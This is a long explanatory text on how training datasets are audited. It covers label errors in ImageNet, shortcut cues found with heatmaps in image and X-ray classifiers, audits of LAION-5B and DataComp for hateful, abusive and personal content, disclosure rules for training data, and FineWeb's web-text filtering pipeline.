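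Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used two vision-language models to look for wrong labels in ImageNet-A, a separate set of photographs chosen because a classifier had misclassified them. The models estimated an error rate of 4%, while a human annotator estimated 10%, and the models missed most of the errors the annotator found.

Guo also compared the two complete relabellings of the validation set. Guo found that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to Volkov and colleagues' annotations and 15.7% according to Beyer and colleagues'. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images. These figures imply that only about 6% of the original labels are wrong according to both, so a large share of the "errors" depends on how the relabellers defined the categories and what they asked people to do.

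Wrong labels are much more common among the images that models tend to misclassify. Of the images that all 66 of Guo's standard classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. A team that builds a difficult test from its models' failures may therefore end up with mostly mislabelled images.

### Categories for people

The full ImageNet database had 2,832 categories for people, some of which should not have been there. Like the rest, they were taken from WordNet, which includes insults. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew attention to these categories, which included an image of a young man drinking beer under "alcoholic" and one of a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser".

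Deng and colleagues noticed that for some categories workers never reached a majority on any image, which suggested that pictures could not illustrate those categories. But voting did not remove "alcoholic", perhaps because a man with a beer fits the stereotype. Workers judged whether an image matched the category and had no obvious way to object to the category itself.

The ImageNet team then reviewed all the person categories and judged 1,593 of them offensive or sensitive. They began removing these categories and about 600,000 images. They also asked crowd workers how easy each of the remaining 1,239 categories was to picture, and only 158 passed. The 1,000-category competition set was hardly affected, since its only categories for people were scuba diver, groom and baseball player.

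### How much a glance can establish

The original workers were asked only whether a picture contained something that could pass for the named object, and the 99.7% accuracy figure is probably about right for that question. Five errors in 1,500 images put the error rate below about 0.8% with 95% confidence, so chance can't explain the gap between this rate and the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found. Volkov and colleagues asked people a harder question, which of 1,000 names belonged to the picture, and gave them more time and better information to answer it.

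The quick human checks were still worth paying for because they turned search results that were about 10% right into labels that are almost 90% right, even by the strict standard of 2026. AlexNet could learn from these labels. Other teams soon relied less on human checking. *LSUN* (2015) describes a dataset with one human label for about every 40 images and a precision of around 90%, and the makers of later collections such as LAION-5B used no human labels.

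Most of the rechecking has covered the 50,000 validation images, which people use to score models. Volkov and colleagues make no claims about the 1.28 million training images. At the experts' pace of 67 seconds per image, one person would need about 12 years to review those, and about 132 years to review the full database of 14.2 million. Even a review that careful could easily miss a cue, like "george" in the spam data, that recurs across thousands of correctly labelled pictures and that a model could use in place of the object.

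## Image classifiers that relied on tags and X-ray markers

Researchers call a cue a "shortcut" if it predicts the label but is not what the designers meant the model to learn, like "george" in the spam data. Checking labels doesn't reveal shortcuts, and they are especially hard to find in photographs, where nobody can list the features a model might use.

### The horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs, labeled with 20 kinds of object, that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds SIFT features into a linear model. The other was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. They scored almost equally well on horses,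 with 80.5 out of 100 for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6 for the deep network.

About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag near the bottom edge, because they came from the same online collection of horse pictures. The Fisher vector classifier relied heavily on this tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased it from a photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Erasing the tag barely changed the deep network's output.

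According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a program had collected the photographs from the website Flickr, and neither the organisers of the PASCAL competition nor its participants noticed the tags for many years. The collection was small enough to check by eye. At two seconds each, one person could look at all the photographs in under six hours, and a random sample of 20 horse photographs would include a tag about 99% of the time. People had probably seen the tags without thinking they mattered. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that people checking such pictures look at the object they expect to find. A tag also looks harmless in any single example, as "george" did.

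The researchers attribute the difference between the classifiers partly to the deep network's earlier training on ImageNet, from which it learned what horse-like animals look like. The Fisher vector method also analyses separate areas of each picture, which makes it easy for the classifier to associate something in one corner with horses.

### How a heatmap divides up a prediction

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag with a heatmap, an image that shows how much each pixel contributed to the model's output. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the output, such as the score for "horse". It divides this score among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels:

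Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the share of the score that belongs to unit *j*, zᵢⱼ is what unit *i* in the layer below contributed to *j*, and Rᵢ is the share that *i* receives. Suppose a network gives a photograph a horse score of 10, with 4 from a unit that responds to legs and 6 from a unit that responds to lettering. If two thirds of the lettering unit's input came from the lower left corner and one third from a fence, the corner receives 4 of the 6 points and the fence 2, so the shares still add up to 10.

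Shares can also be negative. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower half of the picture, so a boat that hid some of the water counted as evidence against the label "boat".

Another common type of heatmap uses the gradient, which for each pixel is how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Both types show where the model's evidence is, but a person still has to work out what about that area matters. The sports car test is useful for this because it changed only the tag, and the prediction changed as a result.

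### Grouping the heatmaps

Looking at a heatmap for every photograph takes at least as long as looking at the photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed a procedure called SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps so that people need to look at only a few from each group. It shrinks each heatmap to a 20 × 20 grid and links it to the heatmaps most similar to it. It then computes the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these links:

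L = D − W

W has a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and D records the number of links each heatmap has. If the heatmaps form completely separate groups, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups. Real groups usually have some links between them, so the procedure looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. (The study used a rescaled version of L, for which the same reasoning holds.)

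The Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps formed four groups. One showed horses and riders, two showed the tag (one in upright photographs, the other in wide ones), and the fourth showed hurdles and other features of riding competitions. The deep network's horse heatmaps formed only one group.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network. The network only accepts square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edges. For aeroplanes, this usually added strips of plain blue sky, and the network had learned to treat such strips as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye and missed this shortcut. To confirm it, they replaced the padding with random noise, and the aeroplane scores fell sharply. Adding plain sky-blue strips to pictures of other things raised their aeroplane scores.

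A person still has to decide whether a group reflects a fault. The method probably works best for cues that appear in similar places across pictures, as tags and borders do.

### Pneumonia models and the hospital an X-ray came from

Shortcuts can be dangerous in medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained deep networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested the networks on new X-rays from both institutions and on 3,807 from Indiana University's hospital network. The three sources provided 158,323 images in total. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

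A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two institutions combined, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images. It also scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, would have scored 0.861 on the combined test. So most of the network's apparent success could have come from telling the institutions apart.

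A separate network, trained to recognise where an X-ray was taken, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test that, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets that each had 10,000 patients from each institution and the same overall rate of pneumonia. Only the distribution of cases between the institutions changed:

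| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on the same institutions | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the rates differed, the better the networks did on the institutions they had trained on, but they did not improve on Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the institution as a shortcut. Whether the shortcut made them worse at Indiana is less certain, because the Indiana data had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the margins of error are wide.

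Heatmaps of the network that recognised institutions highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. The heatmaps divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the institution with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have solved the problem. Zech and colleagues suspect that the cause is subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images.

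Training on images from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Another network identified whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments had different rates of pneumonia and used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went back and looked at the images.

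### COVID-19 models and markers outside the lungs

During the first year of the pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that several of these teams had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources would therefore predict the label perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with the disease.

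DeGrave and colleagues trained similar networks on 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The networks did very well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region. Simpler models showed the same problem. The researchers eventually built and audited hundreds of variants, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

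The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the images, and the images' edges. To test the effect of the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the negative image's log odds by more, and none lowered the positive image's log odds by more.

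They also trained networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs in ways that fit the disease, but also added or removed markers and changed the borders. So the networks may have learned some real signs of COVID-19 along with the shortcuts.

Testing at a new hospital isn't enough to rule out shortcuts, because some work in many places. The patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, for example, can be read from images at any hospital and may be related to who has the disease. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A model could learn to detect the tube and do well at every hospital, yet miss patients in the emergency department who haven't received one. Like the asthma rule, such a model would reflect the treatment patients had received.

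### Do heatmaps depend on what the model learned?

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations such as heatmaps should be required for using these models in hospitals. This requirement makes sense only if the heatmaps are reliable, and researchers had already found reasons to doubt that they are.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and computing the heatmap again. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, so a heatmap that barely changes can't be showing what it learned. In the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights always changes the explanation. A tester can randomise the whole network at once or one layer after another. A second test compares the heatmaps of a network trained on the real labels with those of one trained on shuffled labels.

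Some popular methods fail these tests. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, names guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradients as they pass back through the network, and the related method guided Grad-CAM. Heatmaps from a failing method can still look convincing. If a method only traces the outlines in an image, its heatmap for a photograph of a horse will look like a horse, whatever the network has learned.

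Later work partly defends the methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, for all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified, the saliency maps change when the network's weights are randomised. It also suggests that some of this change may be noise, because randomising the weights makes the network's output less smooth. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images used in the test. Both guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients passed when the test used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label.

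Developers of newer methods still use the randomisation test, as in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). The 2025 paper treats low similarity between the heatmaps before and after randomisation as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. This claims too much, because a heatmap can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that a method is right, although failing it is a good reason to distrust the method.

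### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Even an accurate heatmap may not help someone who doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in image datasets and trained models that demonstrably relied on them. They tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps and similar methods, methods that measure a model's use of a human concept, and methods that rank the training examples behind a prediction. None worked well when the user didn't already know about the shortcut, and they were especially poor at revealing cues that people can't easily see, such as a slight blur in the background. Heatmaps also gave false alarms for models that did not rely on shortcuts.

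*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts, according to its subtitle. It evaluates an explanation method by comparing the method's output for models that use a shortcut with its output for models that don't. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but a hospital that suspects its model uses a shortcut usually has no version without the shortcut for comparison.

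The horse tag was easy to spot with heatmaps because it was small, visible and usually in the same part of the picture. A difference in sharpness across the whole image would be much harder to spot, so it may be easier to test the data for such cues before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one shortcut in chest X-rays. If such a model can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The models detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

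This approach can find cues that people can't see, but each cue needs its own model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes software that checks a whole collection and picks out a subset for people to review. That should save a lot of time, although a shortcut the software doesn't check for could easily remain in the images nobody reviews.

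## LAION-5B, an image dataset audited after release

LAION, a German nonprofit, built LAION-5B so that researchers outside a few large companies could train models that connect pictures with words. The dataset, released in 2022, contains 5.85 billion images with captions, about 400 times as many images as ImageNet. Paid workers looked at every picture kept in ImageNet, but nobody looked at more than small samples of LAION-5B before its release. At two seconds per image, one person working full time would need more than 1,600 years to view it all. Developers soon used parts of the dataset to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

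### How a program chose the pairs

The images came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that also supplies much of the text for language models. A program searched the code of the archived pages for images with alt-text, a description meant for people who can't see the picture. It then downloaded the images and discarded any whose alt-text had fewer than five characters or whose file was smaller than 5 kilobytes. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 300 small rented computers did this work in parallel, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that pace, 50 billion links take four to six months.

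Many alt-texts have little to do with the picture. To remove those pairs, the team used CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million images with text. CLIP turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers, and does the same for a piece of text. Its training pushes the two vectors of a matching pair to point in similar directions. The team measured the match by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

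Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squares. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose a photograph of a dog in the snow has the vector (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. The caption "dog in snow" has the vector (2, −2, 1), also of length 3, so its similarity to the photograph is (4 − 2 + 2) / 9 = 0.44. The caption "free shipping" has the vector (2, 1, −2), also of length 3, so its similarity is (4 + 1 − 4) / 9 = 0.11.

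The program kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored at least 0.26, so it would keep the first caption and discard the second. This step removed about 90% of the roughly 50 billion images. LAION published the rest as a table of links, captions and scores, so anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original websites.

The score measures how well a caption fits a picture according to CLIP, so an abusive caption that matches an abusive picture scores well. CLIP is also prejudiced, as *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) showed with a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption that called it a portrait of an astronaut scored 0.28, and one that called her "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31. LAION's previous dataset, LAION-400M, had a cut-off of 0.3, so the filter would have dropped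 the true caption and kept the false one. The researchers wrote both captions themselves, so the example doesn't show how often this happened.

LAION also used CLIP to look for illegal images, and removed those it found. It left legal pornography and other offensive material in the dataset, with tags that let users filter it out. The tags marked about 3% of the images as unsafe. Schuhmann and colleagues called the dataset unfinished and recommended it only for academic research.

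### Searching the captions

Birhane and colleagues published the first audit within weeks of LAION-400M's release in 2021. That dataset had 413,871,335 image-text pairs and a search page where anyone could look up pictures by typing a word. The researchers searched for nationalities and words for female relatives and got many pornographic images, some showing sexual violence.

The search page used CLIP, so the results might have reflected CLIP's associations more than the data. The researchers therefore searched the captions directly. They found 34,516 captions containing "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, and 34% of these had at least one of seven sexual terms in the caption or the link. The share for "Latina" was 28%. LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the whole dataset was unsafe. Its automatic tag rated 79% of the suspicious "Desi" entries as unlikely to be a problem.

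Those percentages may be too high, because one of the seven terms was "hot", which a simple text search also finds in "photo" and "hotel". The tag may therefore have been right more often than the audit implies. The images from the search page are stronger evidence, because the researchers saw them.

Birhane and colleagues report that looking at the images gave them nausea and headaches, and they worked away from their offices to spare their co-workers. Looking at images is also far more expensive than collecting them. LAION estimated that $5,000 would add at least a billion image-text pairs. Viewing a billion images for two seconds each would take about 555,000 hours, so the same $5,000 would pay the viewers less than one cent an hour.

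Two years later, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, asked whether a larger dataset contains proportionally more hate. They compared LAION-400M with the English part of LAION-5B, which has 2.32 billion image-text pairs, by sampling 100,000 captions from each file in the two datasets. This gave them 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one. A language model estimated the probability that each caption was hateful, targeted at a group, or aggressive, and the researchers counted the captions that scored above a threshold.

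The larger dataset had a higher rate of hateful captions at every threshold. These captions made up at most about 0.6% of the smaller dataset and 0.7% of the larger one. The study reports an overall increase of nearly 12%, which is relative to the smaller dataset's rate, not in percentage points. This figure is cautious because, according to *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier version of the study, it compares the lowest plausible rate for the larger dataset with the highest plausible rate for the smaller one.

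The difference is therefore unlikely to be chance, but size may not be the cause. LAION had also lowered the CLIP cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28, and the researchers suspect that its program had moved on to worse parts of Common Crawl. The rates also depend on what the language model classifies as hate. It gave a 0.90 probability of being hateful to a caption complaining that government spending would go to "illegal immigrants", which some readers would call a political opinion. Even so, 0.7% of 2.32 billion is about 16 million captions, compared with about 2.5 million in the smaller dataset, so a small change in the rate matters less than the growth in the total.

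These audits covered only captions or parts of the data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) extends the work to all of LAION-400M, a smaller dataset, four years after its release.

### The search for abuse images

People who used LAION-5B had suspected for some time that it linked to images of child sexual abuse, but nobody had measured how many. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on the misuse of technology, explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The law does not allow ordinary researchers to search for such images, so they can't inspect them as they would other images.

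*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) avoided this problem by using image fingerprints. Child protection organisations keep databases of these fingerprints, which are numbers computed from known abuse images. A Microsoft service called PhotoDNA fetches an image from a link, computes its fingerprint and checks it against such a database, so the researchers never had to download or see the image. By default the service accepts five links a second, so checking all of LAION-5B at that rate would take 37 years.

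Thiel therefore started with the images that LAION's own tags rated most likely to be pornographic. He sent those that matched known abuse images to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view such material, and they confirmed matches and removed false alarms. He then used the CLIP vectors of the confirmed images to find others with similar content, which gave him hundreds of thousands of new links to check. He also used a separate model to look for abuse images that were not yet in any database, and the Canadian centre reviewed the images it scored as most likely to be abuse.

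PBS reported that the search found more than 3,200 suspected images, of which outside organisations verified about a thousand. LAION later gave the figure as 1,008 working links, or one in 5.8 million in the dataset. By the 3/*n* rule, a random sample would need more than 17 million images for a 95% chance of including at least one, so the targeted search was much better, but nobody can scale up its result to the whole dataset. Thiel told Hendrix that about 30% of the links he checked were already dead, and his "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

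LAION had tried to filter out this material using CLIP and a list of keywords. Thiel thought some of the keywords were poorly chosen. "Underaged", for example, is a legal concept that an image model is unlikely to have learned, and people who post such pictures rarely use the word. He said a child protection organisation could have helped LAION remove every known image during data collection. 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility that their datasets contained such images.

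### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION withdrew its datasets on December 19, 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) added to its notice that European law required the abuse images to be deleted immediately.

Deleting only the abuse links would have let anyone with a copy of the old table, and many people had one, identify them by comparing it with the corrected version. To hide these links among other deletions, LAION (2024) removed far more entries than it needed to from the two cleaned versions it released in August 2024. One version leaves out 65 million entries, chosen by keywords and high pornography scores, and the other leaves out 176 million.

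To find those links, LAION compared fingerprints of its images with more than 16 million from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with a list from Thiel. It found 2,236 matches, including Stanford's 1,008, and concluded that claims of many thousands of such links were wrong. The matches don't support that conclusion, because LAION used exact fingerprints, which change completely if someone resizes or recompresses the picture and can only match images that an organisation has already recorded. The 2,236 matches include dead links, so the number of working links to those images is probably lower, but 2,236 isn't an upper limit on how much abuse material the dataset contained.

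LAION argues that the episode shows the value of open datasets, because anyone can inspect them and report problems. Thiel largely agrees. He told Hendrix that his study was possible only because LAION had been open about its data, and that he suspects closed models have the same problem to varying degrees. LAION also complains, with some justification, that it learned of the report from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the links for weeks or longer.

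But by then, developers had already trained their models, and correcting the table does not change a model already trained on it. Thiel said that thousands of models were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone, and that most of the harm came from the models, not the dataset. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reported that the company Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the hosting site Hugging Face, but this did not affect the copies people had already downloaded. Fortune (2023) and PetaPixel both quote Thiel as saying that a scrape of the whole internet should have stayed within research or been checked much more carefully before release.

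His argument is stronger. The fingerprint databases existed when LAION was building its dataset, and its program was downloading every image anyway. In 2024 LAION recommended that other teams use such databases during collection, because filters alone were not reliable enough. Outsiders could find the mistake because the dataset was open, but a check before release would have prevented it.

Even a perfect fingerprint check would not have solved the whole problem. Thiel says that the early Stable Diffusion models trained on both ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography, and that models can combine the two. To prevent this, a developer has to remove one of these groups of images from the training data, even though each picture in it may be legal.

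### Personal data in one thousandth of a dataset

DataComp CommonPool, released in April 2023 as a successor to LAION-5B, has 12.8 billion captioned images. Its makers warned that it very probably contained sensitive data, and their download program blurs faces by default. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) tested how well such measures worked. In April 2025 they downloaded an official random sample of 12.8 million entries, 0.1% of the total. By then more than a fifth of the links had stopped working.

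To find résumés, a program read the text in every picture and searched it for words such as "resume" and "cover letter". This gave 3,634 downloadable images, and people looked at all of them. They removed illegible and obviously fake documents, which left 805. For each of these, they looked for a public profile that shared at least three details with the document, such as a job title and a graduation year, and found one for 168.

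The sample is one thousandth of the dataset, so the 168 résumés found in it suggest about 168,000 in all. A count of this size typically varies by chance by about its square root, here 13. Hong and colleagues allow for about two and a half times that, or 32 either way, because they made several estimates and wanted all of them to hold. Their range is therefore 136,000 to 200,000. This is probably an underestimate, since the search used English words and many people have no public profile. Some of the résumés disclosed a disability, a criminal record, or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

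In a random sample of 100,000 images, a second face detection program, made by Amazon, found faces in 1,445 images where CommonPool's own program had found none. People checked these and counted 854 real human faces, 357 drawings and 234 false alarms. Scaled up to the full dataset, the 854 real faces correspond to about 109 million images (range 100 to 119 million) with faces that the download program doesn't blur. Most of the faces covered fewer than 400 pixels, about 20 by 20, which means that far fewer than 100 million of them are easy to recognise.

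Both counts depended on people checking what the programs flagged. For example, the tool that Hong and colleagues used to find personal details flagged 1.3 million names in the captions, but many of its detections were wrong.

People who appear in such a dataset can ask for removal only if they know they are in it. Hong and colleagues recount that when someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, one of the dataset's creators told them that the website hosting the images was responsible.

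### Legal duties to examine or disclose training data

Hong and colleagues conclude that European data protection law covers the faces and résumés even though they were on public websites. California's privacy law exempts much "publicly available" information and applies only to businesses, so it probably doesn't cover academics who compile a dataset, though it may well cover a company that trains a model on it. Both laws give people rights over their data, but neither specifies how developers should inspect a training set.

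Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants, comes closer. Developers of these systems must keep track of where the training data came from and how they prepared it, examine it for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and look for gaps. The data must be relevant, representative enough for its purpose and, as far as possible, free of errors. The article doesn't set a number of examples that a person must look at, and training on billions of unchecked pictures doesn't by itself bring an image generator under it.

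Developers don't have to comply yet. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the deadline for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the deadline for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

A different duty already applies to general-purpose models, including large language models. Article 53(1)(d) requires their developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. In the template, developers name the main public datasets and the web domains from which their own crawlers took the most material, and describe how they removed illegal content. The rule has covered new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine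 developers.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must include the data's sources and whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information. xAI sued to stop the law in December 2025, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and compel speech. A federal judge declined to suspend the law in March 2026.

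An outsider can use such a summary to find out whether a developer trained on LAION-5B, and can then examine the public dataset as Thiel and Hong did. If the developer collected its own images, the outsider gets only a list of websites and a description of the filters, and can't run a fingerprint check on the images or draw a random sample of them. A developer would answer California's question about personal information the same way whether its dataset contained one résumé or 136,000.

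## Filtering web text for language models

Language model developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, the web archive that also supplied LAION's images. A corpus made from it can contain trillions of words, so software accepts or rejects nearly every page. People choose the software, set its thresholds and read a few samples of the text.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually full account of filtering web text for pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. It describes how the company Hugging Face turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots, taken between 2013 and 2024, into FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens of English. FineWeb shows how such a pipeline can work, but it is only a rough guide to what any particular company does, because many developers treat their own filtering as a trade secret.

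### From web page to text

A saved web page includes menus, cookie notices and links as well as its main text. Common Crawl offers a plain-text version of each page, but it keeps most of this clutter. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a project that compares ways of filtering text, gives the example of a web page that answers a question about when to use a dash. A stricter extraction program keeps the question and its answer, which fill a few short paragraphs. Common Crawl's version adds well over a hundred lines, including the titles of unrelated questions such as "How could we fake a moon landing now?"

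The FineWeb team looked at the output of several extraction programs and chose one called trafilatura. They then trained one small model on trafilatura's text and another on Common Crawl's, and the first scored clearly higher on standard tests.

Next they applied three filters that other teams had designed. A blocklist of web addresses removed adult sites. A language classifier scored how likely each page was to be in English, and the pipeline dropped pages that scored below 0.65. A set of rules from an earlier corpus, MassiveText, removed pages with problems such as too few words or too much repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remained.

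Penedo and colleagues don't report how much text they had before these steps. C4, an older corpus that Google researchers made from a single snapshot, gives some idea of how much filtering can remove. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted 1.4 trillion tokens in that snapshot's English pages and 156 billion in C4, so C4's filters removed 89%.

### Removing duplicates

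The web is full of copied pages, and Common Crawl also saves many pages again in later snapshots. Comparing every document with every other would take far too long, so FineWeb's pipeline uses a shortcut called MinHash, which cuts each document into overlapping sequences of five words. A hash function turns each sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals the share of their combined sequences that appear in both.

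The pipeline does this with 112 different hash functions and sorts the 112 results into 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group, which happens with probability

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

For two documents with a similarity of 0.75, s⁸ is about 0.10 and P is 77%. At a similarity of 0.85, P is almost 99%, and at 0.5 it is about 5%. If document A matches C and C matches B, the program treats all three as copies, even if A and B have less in common, and keeps one at random.

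At first the team removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest. This left only 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on them did little better than models trained with no duplicates removed. To find out why, the team took a 2013 snapshot that had lost about 90% of its text and trained one model on the remaining text and another on the discarded text, after removing duplicates within it. The model trained on the discarded text did better. The team then looked at both sets and found more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages in the remaining text. Good pages probably stay online longer and reappear in later snapshots, so removing them from the older snapshot leaves mostly low-quality ones.

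The team therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which reduced 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion. They also tried keeping just one document per web address, but this cut the 20 trillion to 5.6 trillion and made the models worse. However, the pipeline in *Dolma* (2024), a paper on another open corpus, starts by dropping the 53.2% of documents whose address has already appeared.

FineWeb may contain the same page dozens of times, and a person reading a random sample would not notice. Penedo and colleagues simulated a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document appears 100 times. A random sample of a billion tokens, far more than anyone would read, contained almost no repeats.

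### Rules chosen by training small models

C4's makers wrote their filtering rules largely by looking at the data. One rule deletes every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark, and another deletes every page that contains a curly bracket, a sign of computer code. The FineWeb team tested these rules by training models with and without them. The punctuation rule helped most on one important test, but the team left it out because it removed about 30% of the text. The other rules together removed about 7%.

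They then looked for new rules more systematically by computing over 50 statistics, such as average line length, for a better and a worse collection of pages. The worse collection was what remained of the 2013 snapshot after their failed attempt to remove duplicates. Where a statistic differed between the two, they examined charts of it to pick a cut-off. For example, pages where at most 12% of lines end in punctuation were much more common in the worse collection. They trained models on text filtered by each of the 16 resulting candidate rules and kept three, which concern line endings, repeated lines and short lines.

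The paper gives the cut-off for repeated lines as 10% of a page's characters in one place and 1% in another. Readers have to check the published code to find out which was used to filter the corpus.

| Step | What people decided | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Which program to use, after looking at its output | Removes menus and other clutter (no figure) |
| Addresses, language, basic rules | Which existing filters to adopt; an English score of at least 0.65 | Leaves 36 trillion tokens |
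| Duplicates | How similar copies must be; comparison within one snapshot only | Removes 44%, leaving 20 trillion |
| C4's rules | Which ones to use | Removes about 7% |
| New rules | Three rules out of 16, with cut-offs | Removes about 22%, leaving 15 trillion |

The team trained more than 70 small models to make these decisions. They report looking at pages to choose the extraction program and to understand the problem with duplicates, but they don't say how many pages. Otherwise they relied on test scores.

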